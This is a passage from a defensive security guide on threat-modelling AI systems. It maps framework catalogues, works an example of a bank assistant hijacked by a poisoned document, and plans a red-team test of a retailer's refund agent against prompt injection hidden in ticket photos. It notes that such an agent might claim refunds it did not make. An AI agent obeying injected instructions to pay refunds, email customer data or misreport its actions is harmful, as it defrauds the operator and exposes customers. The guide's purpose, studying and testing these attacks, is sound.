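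Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 had four or more stages, although the introduction still gives 15. The rows of their table support the higher figure. But four stages is an easy threshold to meet, because all 36 attacks have an initial access and an objective, and 33 also have privilege escalation. Most attacks therefore need only one more stage to qualify.

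The table has only one example of reconnaissance and two of command and control, and no attack has more than five stages, so the full chain is a composite of different attacks. The researchers also describe a steady increase in the number of stages, from two or three in 2023 to as many as five. But only three of the cases date from 2023, and Morris II already had five stages in March 2024. Most of the cases are demonstrations, so the trend may partly reflect what researchers chose to attempt.

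### One attack under each framework

Suppose a customer sends the bank a complaint with hidden instructions in an attached document. The bank's system adds the document to a collection that an internal assistant searches. A week later, an employee asks about recent complaints. The assistant fetches the document, follows the instructions, looks up other customers' account details and emails them to an outside address.

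| Framework | Classification | What an analyst would look into |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001), AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The order of the steps and where the bank could have stopped them |
| NIST | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015), Compromising Connected Resources (NISTAML.039) | Research on this type of attack and the limits of known defences |
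| OWASP, language models | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, Excessive Agency, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Why the assistant could email outsiders at all |
| OWASP, agents | Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | How the document changed the agent's task |
| STRIDE | Tampering, information disclosure, elevation of privilege, repudiation | Whether the logs can show that the document, and not the employee, caused the email |
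| MAESTRO | Data operations, agent frameworks, evaluation and observability | Which teams own the affected layers, and whether monitoring covered all of them |
| Promptware | Initial access, persistence, actions on objective, and privilege escalation if the model would normally refuse | How long the text could stay active and whether it could spread |

If the assistant had only shown the account details in its answer instead of emailing them, LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) would fit better than Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. ATLAS labels don't lead an analyst to consider the employee, who might come under suspicion because the email went out during their session. Someone working through STRIDE would reach that problem under repudiation.

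Two real products had similar weaknesses. Brodt and colleagues give four stages to GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, and three to an attack on Notion AI through an uploaded document. The extra stage is persistence, because GeminiJack's shared document or calendar invitation stayed in storage until a search fetched it. However, the entry for GeminiJack under privilege escalation is "Zero-click RAG", which describes how the attack began without any action by the user, not a jailbreak. Under a stricter reading, both attacks might therefore have only three stages.

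### Attack classes missing from ATLAS

In June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues named five attack classes that they could not find in ATLAS. None of the five has its own entry among the techniques numbered up to AML.T0075 in release 2026.07 of MITRE's data file, a range that includes the techniques on privacy, poisoning and model theft. However, the descriptions of existing entries cover parts of several of these classes.

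| Class | What the attacker does | Closest text in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Deduces a missing detail in someone's record | Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001) mentions reconstructing sensitive features |
| Property inference | Uncovers a general fact about the training data | Infer Training Data Membership (AML.T0024.000) includes "global characteristics" of the data |
| Prompt stealing | Works out someone's prompt from the output, such as a generated image | Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) covers only the system's own instructions |
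| Adversarial fine-tuning | Trains a model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) includes fine-tuning to reduce refusals |
| Rowhammer | Accesses computer memory so rapidly that nearby bits flip, to alter or reveal a model's weights | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers direct changes to weights, but not this method |

Property inference and adversarial fine-tuning are therefore in the catalogue, though hard to find, and attribute inference arguably is too. Their lack of separate identifiers still matters when a team measures coverage. A team that had tested only for membership inference could mark AML.T0024.000 as done and never consider property inference, which reveals different information and needs different tests.

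NIST's taxonomy is a better starting point than ATLAS for a system trained on sensitive data, because it has separate identifiers for property inference and for reconstruction attacks, which include attribute inference. However, Kiribuchi and colleagues found no NIST entry for adversarial fine-tuning or for malicious code in model files, both of which ATLAS covers.

### Published comparisons

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues rated 16 frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats to multi-agent systems, in which several agents share tools, memory and tasks. The OWASP Agentic Security Initiative came first, with 65.3% coverage. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office did best on the development and operation of systems. The weakest areas across all the frameworks were unpredictable behaviour, with a mean score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. The researchers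 had expected an average of at least 2. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

OWASP's 65.3% may overstate its coverage. The researchers also say that no framework achieved majority coverage of any category, which is hard to reconcile with a total of almost two-thirds. One possible explanation is that the percentage is the mean score on a scale from 1 to 3, divided by 3. A framework that covered nothing would then get 33%, and OWASP's mean would be 1.96, which is 48% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest.

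The choice of threats also affected the ranking. A generative AI model drafted about 1,700 candidates from descriptions of agent systems, and one certified professional did the initial review. The prompts required each threat to differ from those already documented for single models, including the ones in NIST's publications. This favoured a list written for agents over frameworks that concentrate on established attacks. The study is a reason for a team with several cooperating agents to read OWASP's agent material, but it is weak evidence about which framework is best for anything else.

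*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates the main frameworks "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on seven dimensions. ATLAS gets a "Yes" for AI security and a "Partial" for supply chain and for coverage of a system's life cycle. It gets a "No" for content safety, for multiple agents and tools, for multimodal systems (those that handle images or sound as well as text) and for combining all of these in one framework. NIST gets one "Yes" and six "Partial", and Cisco's own framework gets "Yes" on all seven.

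Cisco sells AI security products, and the dimensions closely match the design principles of its own framework. Some of the ratings are also hard to defend. ATLAS has covered altered images and attacks through physical objects since 2021, so the "No" for multimodal systems seems wrong. MITRE added 14 entries on agents in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report, although few concern agents working together. The "No" for content safety is fair, because ATLAS has only a few broad entries for harm to users and society. Chang and colleagues list 25 categories of harmful content, which could help a team that filters a model's output.

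Both comparisons measure what the documents contain. Neither tests whether people find more real weaknesses with one framework than with another. A better study would give several teams the same system with known flaws, assign each team a framework, and count the flaws each team finds.

### One catalogue or several

The main reasons to use one catalogue are that it saves work and keeps records consistent. Analysts often disagree about labels even within a single catalogue, and each additional one adds more judgements to check and more releases to follow. Adding up labels from several catalogues also produces a meaningless total. The complaint sent to the bank is one attack but has eleven labels in the first three rows of the table above, so a team that counted labels would greatly exaggerate the number of threats it had examined. Incident responders, testers and managers also need to compare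 their records, which is much easier if they all use the same identifiers.

Each list leads people to overlook something, which is a reason to combine several. An analyst who used only ATLAS could miss the excessive permissions and the employee's inability to prove what happened. One who used only OWASP's lists would have no sequence of attack steps to test. STRIDE works well for the login page and the customer database, but an analyst using it would need to know about membership inference already to think of looking for it.

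The best compromise is probably to keep records in one catalogue and use the others as checklists. Most teams that protect an AI system should use ATLAS as their main catalogue, with ATT&CK for the ordinary parts of the network, because both describe attacks step by step and give each technique an identifier. A team designing a new system can start with STRIDE, or with MAESTRO if several agents work together, then use ATLAS to work out how an attacker might cause each failure. Developers can use the OWASP lists in design reviews. NIST's taxonomy is most useful to people who write standards or contracts, or need to read the research behind an attack. None of these replaces a catalogue of security controls, such as NIST's SP 800-53.

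If a checklist reveals a threat that ATLAS lacks, the team should describe it in plain words and add "no ATLAS entry" with the release number. Labelling it as the nearest technique would hide the gap and might later make the threat look tested when it wasn't. For example, the threat model could describe the bank's repudiation problem as "we cannot tell from the logs whether a user or a retrieved document caused an email", which an engineer can act on without an ATLAS identifier.

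## Building a threat model of one system

ATLAS describes attacks on other people's systems. A threat model works out which of them could succeed against one particular system, how often, and at what cost. MITRE outlines the work in AI Red Team (AML.M0035), a mitigation it added to ATLAS in July 2026, but leaves most of the choices to the team. The steps are:

1. Draw the system and its data flows.
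2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. List what must be protected.
4. State who might attack, and with what access.
5. Filter the catalogue.
6. Join the remaining techniques into attack paths.
7. Rank the paths.
8. Decide what to test or fix.

The following example and its figures are invented. An online retailer runs a refund desk, where customers open a ticket, describe the problem and attach photos. A fraud classifier scores each claim using the customer's history, the item and the photos, and sends high-scoring claims to a member of staff. An AI agent handles the rest. It reads the ticket, searches the retailer's policy documents and can issue refunds of up to £200. The team already worries about three attacks: hidden instructions in a ticket, false claims designed to fool the classifier, and a malicious software package that exposes the retailer's credentials.

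### Drawing the system

The diagram should show where data enters, where it goes and who can change it on the way. In MITRE's outline, the diagram also includes external services, points where a person makes a decision, and points where someone could access a model during training or use. The refund desk's diagram should therefore include the build server, which assembles the software from downloaded packages, and the past decisions that the retailer uses to train the classifier. Both are easy to forget because no customer's ticket passes through them.

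It is reasonable to give a component its own box in the diagram if different people can write to it or if it has different permissions. The agent and the refund tool need separate boxes even if they run on the same machine, because only the tool holds the key to the payment system. A single box labelled "AI" would hide the attack paths, while a diagram of every server would take weeks to draw and few people would read it.

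The refund desk has at least five trust boundaries, which are points where data passes from a less trusted source to a more trusted component.

| Data flow | Who can influence it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets and photos to the classifier and agent | Any customer | The text contains instructions, or the photo is fake |
| Policy documents to the agent | Staff with editing rights, or anyone using their accounts | One false rule affects many refunds |
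| Agent to the refund tool | Anyone whose text the agent has read | Text becomes a payment |
| Downloaded packages to the build server | The packages' publishers | Malicious code runs next to stored keys |
| Past decisions to the classifier's training data | Staff, and fraudsters whose claims succeeded | The classifier learns to treat successful fraud as normal |

A team is most likely to miss the third boundary, because it is natural to trust requests from the company's own software. The agent may be following a customer's text, so the refund tool should check each request as if the customer had written it.

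The diagram should also show which component enforces the £200 limit. In this example the refund tool does, so a prompt injection can't get round the limit, but a thief with the payment key can. If the limit were only in the agent's instructions, an injection might get round it. Only a limit set at the payment provider would restrict the thief too.

### What to protect, and from whom

The retailer has to protect its money, its customers' addresses and order histories, the payment key and the records of why it paid each refund. It also has to keep the service running for honest customers. Foundjem and colleagues sort the assets of machine-learning systems into five layers (data, software, storage, systems and network), which can help identify any assets missing from this list.

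Harms are easier to rank than assets. "Money" could mean one false refund or an emptied account, so it helps to write down who would lose what. The definition of harm should stay broad, because a stolen payment key costs the retailer just as much even if the agent behaved correctly. As Krawczyk and colleagues describe it, the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, a scheme for classifying incidents, counts an event as an AI harm only if it is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. That restriction makes sense for an incident database, but in a threat model it could exclude the stolen key.

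MITRE's outline covers each attacker's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints. Access matters most at this stage because it determines where an attack path can start.

| Attacker | Starting access | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | One account, through which they send tickets and see the results | Needs a real order and may lose the account |
| Fraud group | Many accounts, and wording or photos that worked before | Needs orders on every account |
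| Publisher of a malicious package | Code on the build server, if the retailer installs it | May not know that the retailer exists |
| Employee, or someone using their login | Policy documents and perhaps the review queue | Logs record the account |
| The retailer's own agent, acting wrongly without an attacker | Its tools and documents | The £200 limit |

Some teams start with named criminal groups instead. This gives realistic detail and suits a bank or ministry that knows who targets it. Most retailers don't know who targets them, and a list based on access also covers attackers nobody has thought of.

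### Filtering by platform and maturity

The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 178 techniques and sub-techniques, so the team needs to filter them into a shorter list for each component. A quick way to check a filter is to see whether it keeps the attacks the team already worries about.

| Attack | Keeping only Agentic AI entries | Keeping only Realized entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a ticket | Loses nothing | Loses the planting of the prompt, the injection and the use of the tool |
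| Evasion of the fraud classifier | Loses Manual Modification and Evade AI Model | Loses only Verify Attack |
| Malicious package | Loses Malicious Package, Unsecured Credentials and Valid Accounts | Loses nothing |

The refund desk includes all four of ATLAS's platforms, so filtering by platform for the whole system would remove nothing. It works better to filter for one component at a time. ATLAS labels 119 entries Agentic AI, 70 Predictive AI and 61 Enterprise, and many entries have more than one label. The classifier's maintainers can start with the 70 Predictive AI entries, and the build server's maintainers with the 61 Enterprise entries.

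One of three reasonable ways to use maturity is to keep only the Realized techniques. That leaves 68 entries, each used in at least one real attack, which is useful when a team has a day to spare or has to persuade a sceptical manager. But it removes nearly all of the hidden-instructions attack. The labels can also lag behind events. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a set of threat scenarios from the security company Intrinsec, includes a case that Microsoft reported in February 2026. Websites had added "Summarize with AI" buttons with hidden prompts that told the visitor's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Intrinsec counts this as a real incident of indirect prompt injection, but in July ATLAS still labelled the indirect form only Demonstrated. MITRE may not regard a company that promotes itself this way as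 a threat actor.

Excluding only the 18 Feasible techniques is less drastic but saves little work, and some of them matter to the refund desk. Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) includes flooding an agent with minor actions that need human approval. A fraud group could fill the retailer's review queue before a holiday weekend and hope that tired staff approve everything. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), also Feasible, covers false information in the documents an agent searches. A team that excluded it might still find the problem under RAG Poisoning, which is Demonstrated.

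The third choice, keeping every technique and using maturity only to decide what to read first, is best for most teams. It especially suits a system that will run for years, since attackers may adopt today's laboratory techniques in that time.

A better reason to remove a technique is that no attacker on the list has the access it requires. The retailer rents its language model, and none of its listed attackers can poison that model's training data. Poisoning should stay on the list for the classifier, because fraudsters whose claims succeeded have already contributed to its training data. The team should record why it removed each technique, so that someone can restore it if circumstances change, for example if the retailer starts fine-tuning its own language model. The team can keep these notes in MITRE's ATLAS Navigator or in a spreadsheet.

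### Building attack paths

A team can build an attack path forwards from what an attacker can reach, or backwards from a harm. Working forwards can reveal harms nobody expected, but the number of branches grows quickly. Working backwards keeps the team focused on the harms it cares about. For the refund desk, the team can start with "the retailer pays money it shouldn't" and ask what must have happened just before. Either the agent obeyed an attacker, a false claim looked genuine, or somebody else had the payment key.

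Intrinsec uses ATLAS for steps specific to AI and ATT&CK for the rest of the intrusion, which is a sensible rule. Where both catalogues describe a step, the team can record both identifiers but count the step once. All three paths below end in Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000).

| Path | What has to happen | Catalogue entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden instructions | A ticket with instructions in a photo gets past the classifier to the agent | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) |
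| | The agent follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001; ATT&CK T1698) |
| | The refund tool accepts the agent's request | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) |
| 2. Evasion | A false claim with an edited photo scores below the fraud threshold | Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003), Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| | The agent approves the claim | None |
| | Nobody reverses the payment | None |
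| 3. Malicious package | The build server installs the package | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (AML.T0010.001; ATT&CK T1195), Malicious Package (AML.T0011.001) |
| | The package's code finds the payment key | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055; ATT&CK T1552) |
| | The thief uses the key from outside | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012; ATT&CK T1078) |

The use of a photo in path 1 is realistic. MITRE's description of AML.T0093 names ticketing systems as a target and mentions instructions hidden in images, screenshots and invoices.

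Two steps in path 2 have no catalogue entry because the retailer performs them, not the attacker. They still belong in the path because the fraudster gets nothing if the agent refuses the claim. The fraudster may first make a few small claims to learn what gets through, a technique listed in ATLAS as Verify Attack (AML.T0042). MITRE warns that this can be hard to detect because it may take very few queries.

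Path 3 resembles a real incident, AML.CS0053. Someone published a package on the npm registry under the name of Postmark, an email delivery service. The package let agents send email, and its early versions were harmless. When it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a version that secretly sent them a copy of every email. A retailer that checked the package only when first installing it would have found nothing wrong.

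Larger threat models need software to keep the attack paths in order. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* page describes Attack Flow, a tool that helps defenders turn evidence from incidents into connected steps. It could also show imagined attack paths, though a whiteboard is enough for three short ones.

### Ranking the paths

In its outline, MITRE says to prioritise by likelihood and severity but gives no formula. The simplest method is to rate each as high, medium or low, which is quick and avoids false precision when a team has no data. But one "medium" may be ten times as likely as another, and the ratings do not show how several unlikely steps combine. If a team instead adds up scores, as Anthropic does for its banned accounts, a path with an impossible step could still rank highly.

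If the team can make rough numerical estimates, it can calculate an expected loss:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × loss per success

Each p is the probability that a step works, given that all the earlier steps have worked.

| Path | Attempts per year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden instructions | 400 | 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.03 | £150 | £1,800 |
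| 2. Evasion | 1,000 | 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.12 | £120 | £14,400 |
| 3. Malicious package | 2 | 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.02 | £300,000 | £12,000 |

The team has to define what counts as one attempt on each path. In path 1, an attempt is one attacker sending one ticket. In path 2, it is one false claim, and in path 3, it is the release of one malicious version of a package that the retailer uses. Preparation, such as editing the photo, is not a separate step because the attacker finishes it before the attempt begins.

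The retailer can base much of its probability estimate for path 2 on its own fraud records. For path 1, a test of its own agent would be far better than published results from other settings. The estimate for path 3 is mostly judgement. ATLAS case counts can't supply any of these probabilities.

Expected loss also does not distinguish a steady cost from a rare disaster. Path 2 costs the retailer about £1,200 every month. Path 3 will most likely cost nothing this year, but has about an 18% chance of happening at least once in five years. If losing £300,000 would bankrupt the retailer, path 3 should come first despite its lower expected loss. The team could also rank harms such as exposed customer addresses separately, to avoid putting a price on them.

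### How the ranking changes

The ranking depends heavily on assumptions that are not visible in a single set of estimates. Each path ranks first under at least one of the assumptions below.

| Assumption | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimates, one try per attacker | £1,800 | **£14,400** | £12,000 |
| Ranges instead of single estimates | £3,720 | £16,800 | **£44,400** |
| 20 tries in path 1, each with a new 5% chance of injection | **£23,100** | £14,400 | £12,000 |
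| 20 tries in path 1, but only one attacker in ten can write text that works | £3,600 | **£14,400** | £12,000 |
| Classifier and agent in path 2 treated as independent | £1,800 | £5,760 | **£12,000** |

Suppose the team thinks its figure for path 3 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If it considers £1,200, £12,000 and £120,000 equally likely, the average is £44,400, nearly four times the middle value. The retailer knows more about path 2, so the team uses a factor of two, which raises the average only to £16,800. A factor of five for path 1 gives an average of £3,720. Path 3 now ranks first, because a very high value raises the average more than a very low one reduces it.

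This doesn't mean that path 3 is probably the most expensive. If the errors are unrelated, it costs more than path 2 in only four of the nine combinations of their values. Averages alone hide this, so a team should report the ranges too. With more inputs, a short simulation that draws a value from each range thousands of times shows how the possible costs are spread. Multiplying all the lowest values together, then all the highest, makes the range look wider than it probably is.

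Retries matter most in path 1. When an injection fails, the agent ignores the hidden text and answers the ticket, so the attacker loses almost nothing and can try again with different wording. In path 2, the retailer closes an account after a failed false claim, and the 1,000 attempts already include any made from a new account.

If each of the 400 attackers in path 1 sends up to 20 tickets and stops after the first refund, probably only the injection gets a new chance with each ticket, because the classifier and the refund tool are likely to treat the same account in much the same way each time. An attacker then succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 38%. This gives the £23,100 annual loss in the table and still puts path 1 first. Applying the 3% success rate independently to every ticket would probably overstate the risk, giving a success probability of 1 − 0.97²⁰,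 or about 46%, and an annual loss of about £27,400.

Even that may be too high. A 5% success rate could mean that every attacker has a 5% chance with each ticket. It could also mean that one attacker in ten can write text that works half the time and the others never succeed. A test with one try per attacker can't distinguish these cases. After 20 tries, about 64% of attackers get an injection to work in the first case and only 10% in the second. The resulting losses are £23,100 and £3,600. The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier fell between these extremes.

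Steps within one try can also depend on each other. Suppose tests of path 2 show that the classifier misses 30% of false claims and that the agent, tested separately, approves 20% of false claims. Both rely on the same photo, and an edited photo that fools one will often fool the other. Among the false claims that the classifier misses, the agent approves 50%, so 15% of all false claims get past both, rather than the 6% found by multiplying the separate rates. A team that used the 20% figure would estimate the annual loss at £5,760 and rank path 2 well below path 3. It can avoid this mistake by testing the agent on claims that have already got past the classifier.

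The paths can also affect each other. Someone who broke in through the malicious package might find the fraud threshold and sell it to people making false claims, which would raise the success rate in path 2.

### Deciding what to test or fix

A test is worth running if its result could change what the team does. Path 1 is a good candidate because it moves from last place to first if attackers can keep improving their text. To test this, the team should let its testers revise their messages after each failure.

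Path 2 needs a different kind of test. The retailer has already paid thousands of claims, so staff could re-examine a random sample of a few hundred and count the false ones. This is cheaper than hiring people to invent new frauds, and it measures what real customers do. It would miss frauds that staff can't recognise even on a second look.

The team should probably skip the test for path 3, because taking the payment key off the build server is worthwhile whether malicious packages are common or rare, and it may cost less than the test. If removing the key reduced the chance of the malicious code finding a working key from 0.50 to 0.05, the expected loss would fall from £12,000 to £1,200.

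The team should also look for steps that several paths share. Paths 1 and 2 both end at the refund tool, so a monthly cap on refunds per account would limit both. The cap would not affect path 3, because the thief would use the payment key directly.

Accepting a risk is also a legitimate decision. The retailer might decide that £1,800 a year is not worth an engineer's time. The record should include who accepted the risk, the estimate they relied on and when they will review the decision.

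### What published threat models found

Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* is one of the more practical published applications of ATLAS. It maps 12 threat scenarios to ATLAS and ATT&CK for four kinds of deployment, from assistants built into purchased software to companies that train their own models. It illustrates the scenarios with 20 real incidents and 16 research cases. Supply-chain compromise and misuse of agents' tools each have six cases, more than any other scenario, and Intrinsec suggests they are currently the most important risks.

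The case counts only weakly support that ranking, because Intrinsec chose the public reports it considered most relevant. Intrinsec's other main finding is probably more useful. Much of the harm came from ordinary methods, such as phishing and stolen accounts, combined with AI features that had too much access.

In Intrinsec's path for indirect prompt injection, the attacker first gains the ability to change content the model will retrieve, for example through phishing or a compromised account. The refund desk is easier to attack, because anyone with an order can open a ticket. Intrinsec's scenarios cover only language models, so a retailer that started from them would find paths 1 and 3 but have no reason to consider its fraud classifier.

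Foundjem and colleagues searched more broadly. They collected 93 threats (26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers) and examined 854 software repositories for known flaws. The dependencies behind the most severe flaws included TensorFlow, OpenSSL and Pillow, a library for processing images. The retailer's software has to open every photo a customer sends. This suggests a fourth path, in which a specially made photo exploits a flaw in the image library before the agent or the classifier processes it. ATLAS and ATT&CK both cover this under Exploit Public-Facing Application.

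Some of the study's other results need checking. The researchers list model theft through commercial interfaces and leaks of memorised training data among the threats missing from ATLAS, but ATLAS has included Extract AI Model since 2021 and LLM Data Leakage since 2023. These threats look more like new examples of existing techniques than new techniques. The researchers also say that convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly for images, are among the most targeted models, but their examples include GPT-2, a language model with a different design.

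Published counts can disagree about which part of a system attackers target most. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in which 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the deployment. Most of Intrinsec's cases, however, involve the systems around the model. The 500 attacks reportedly come from an ATLAS dataset, but ATLAS had only 68 case studies in July 2026, so the analysis must have counted something other than case studies.

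These studies can help a company find attack paths but not rank them. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw comes closer to a threat model of one system, but OpenClaw's users differ in their tools and data, so each would still have to estimate their own losses.

### Common failures

A common mistake is to list every ATLAS technique, which produces a spreadsheet with 178 rows, most of them rated "medium", and no order of events. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends ATLAS partly because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". Working through the whole catalogue can also become a checkbox exercise. A team can test the list by picking a row and asking which component the technique affects and what the attacker would do next. If nobody can answer, the row isn't yet part of a threat model.

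Other threat models ignore ordinary network routes. Every attack path in them starts with a prompt, and they list no ATT&CK identifiers or Enterprise techniques. This often happens when the AI team builds the threat model without the people who run the servers. For the refund desk, such a model would include hidden text in a photo but not a stolen staff password, even though an intruder might be able to use the password to approve refunds in the review queue without touching the agent.

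A threat model usually misses the supply chain because its diagram leaves it out. If the diagram shows only what happens after a customer opens a ticket, it has no build server or downloaded packages, and path 3 cannot appear. Another sign of the omission is that nobody can say which packages the agent uses or who decides when to update them. A list of those packages should include the agent's add-on tools, since the Postmark package was one.

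Finally, many threat models are accurate when the team finishes them but are never updated. In its outline, MITRE says to repeat the exercise when the system, its components, its intended use or its environment changes. Suppose the retailer raises the refund limit from £200 to £1,000, and the average loss in path 1 rises from £150 to £750. The expected loss rises to £9,000 a year, even though the attackers and the model haven't changed. A developer might make this change in five minutes, so the threat model needs an owner who is told about such changes.

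An outdated threat model is fairly easy to spot. It may not give a catalogue release number, or its diagram may omit tools that the agent has. Its ATT&CK column may still list Defense Evasion as an Enterprise tactic, although MITRE split that tactic in April 2026.

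## Planning and running a red-team exercise

A red-team exercise is worth running when the threat model leaves open a question that can be settled only by attacking the system. For the refund desk, the question is whether attackers who hide instructions in a ticket's photo can succeed by trying again with new wording. If they can, that path could move from last to first in the retailer's ranking.

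### Objective, scope and permission

The objective should name the decision that depends on the result. "Test the agent for prompt injection" leaves open what the retailer will do afterwards. The retailer already has the figures for a better objective. It expects 400 attackers a year and loses £150 to each one who succeeds, so its yearly loss is £60,000 multiplied by the share of attackers who get a refund. Suppose that having staff approve every refund on a ticket with a photo would stop these attacks and cost £6,000 a year. Approval is then worth paying for if more than 10% of attackers succeed, so the exercise has to find out whether more than 10% do.

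The scope lists what the testers may access. Here it would include the ticket form and separate copies of the classifier, agent and refund tool, connected to a dummy payment account. It would exclude real customers' tickets, staff accounts and the payment provider. Testing on copies protects customers and money, but the results are misleading if the copies' model version, instructions, policy documents or refund rules differ from the live system's. The team should compare these before the first test.

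Someone with authority over the system must give written permission that lists the testers' names, the dates, the permitted techniques and an emergency contact. Because the retailer rents its language model, its own permission may not be enough. A provider that sees hundreds of malicious prompts may close the account, so the retailer should check the terms and ask the provider before testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models. None replied, and the researchers left those models out.

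The document should also state who can stop the exercise and for what reasons, which makes it harder for managers to end a test just because it is finding too many weaknesses. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. One recalled that on the fifth day of a test the boss hinted that the defenders ought to win. Another had found a way to pause the sensors behind a weather-forecasting system, and furious managers ordered the team to halt.

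The testers should start with the access that the threat model gives the attacker, which for this path is one customer account with an order. They should see only the replies a customer would see. Giving them the agent's instructions and logs would help them find weaknesses faster, but their success rate would no longer estimate how often a dishonest customer would succeed.

### Emulation and open-ended search

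For adversary emulation, the testers might take the ATLAS case in which an email made Copilot give out false bank details, replace the email with a ticket and the bank details with a refund, and work through the steps. They can repeat the test after every software update and check which steps set off an alert, but it shows only whether known attacks work. Strict emulation, which copies real attackers, isn't possible for this path yet. The only ATLAS incident that describes a prompt injection is Skynet, whose injection failed, so the retailer would be copying researchers instead.

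In an open-ended search, testers receive a starting point and a harm, such as a refund that the policy forbids, and look for any route between them. They may find a route that nobody has recorded, but the result depends heavily on who is searching. If they find nothing, it is hard to say what they have ruled out.

The refund desk needs both kinds of testing. Two specialists with full access to the agent's instructions and logs could spend two days searching for weaknesses. A larger group with only a customer's access could then attempt the hidden-instructions path under fixed rules, which would give the team a success rate it can interpret. The team should exclude the specialists' successes from that rate.

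### Test cases at the level of procedures

A tester who receives only the name of a technique, such as "LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect", won't know what to send or when to stop. A test case needs a procedure with a starting state, an action, a number of attempts and an expected result.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team records its work. Each record lists the system, the person the testers imitate, the tactics and techniques, the procedure, the weakness and the impact. The team uses ATLAS and ATT&CK identifiers whenever possible.

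In one of these records, a model that reads both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers put the instructions in an image. Microsoft filed the image attack under LLM Prompt Injection, which also covers typed injections. A team that marked the technique as tested after trying only typed text would have missed the weakness. The refund desk's test cases should therefore vary where the instructions appear, how they are disguised and which language they use.

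The team also has to define success before testing starts, or testers will be tempted to count near misses. For the refund desk, the evidence should come from the refund tool's records, because the agent might say it has issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one without saying so. Each test order should be one that the policy clearly excludes, such as an item bought two years ago. Whenever a ticket results in a refund, the team should resubmit it several times without the hidden text. If the agent still pays, it has a fault that the injection did not cause.

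### A one-page plan for the refund desk

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether more than 10% of attackers get at least one improper refund within 20 tickets |
| Scope | Ticket form, copies of the classifier, agent and refund tool, dummy payment account |
| Starting access | One customer account with an order that the policy excludes from refunds |
| Testers | 30 people who did not build the system, working separately |
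| Attempts | Up to 20 tickets each, with new wording after every failure; a tester stops after one refund |
| Logs | Every ticket, photo, fraud score, agent request, tool response and alert, joined by ticket number |
| Stop at once if | A test reaches a real customer or real money, or someone finds signs of a real intruder |
| Pause if | Anyone changes the model, its instructions or the refund rules |
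| End | When all 30 testers have finished, whatever the results so far |

| Step and catalogue entry | What counts as success | What defenders should see |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket carries instructions in its photo: Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | The classifier passes the ticket to the agent | The photo, its fraud score and a warning that it contains text addressed to an assistant |
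| The agent follows them: LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001; ATT&CK T1698) | The agent requests a refund that it does not request without the hidden text | The text the agent read, next to the request it made |
| The refund tool pays: AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Money reaches the dummy account | An alert that the refund matches no policy rule, with a link to the ticket |

The exercise also tests the predictions in the last column. If the tool pays and no alert appears, the retailer learns that its monitoring missed the attack, even if few testers succeed. The staff who watch for alerts should not know the dates, but one manager must, so that nobody calls the police. Afterwards, the testers and defenders can replay the successful tickets together and improve the alerts as they go, a practice called purple teaming.

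The stopping rule prevents a common overestimate of an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time. A team that stops at its first success and divides one by the number of attempts would, on average, report a rate of about 8%. In the plan, each tester may stop after one refund because the team is counting successful testers, not successful tickets.

### How many attempts are enough

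A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a ticket that fails once can work when it is sent again. The table uses the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to give the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds when each has success rate p.

| True success rate | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 53% |
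| 1% | 10% | 63% | 78% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

A tester who gives up after ten tries will usually miss an attack that works 2% of the time, while an attacker who tries 100 times will probably find it.

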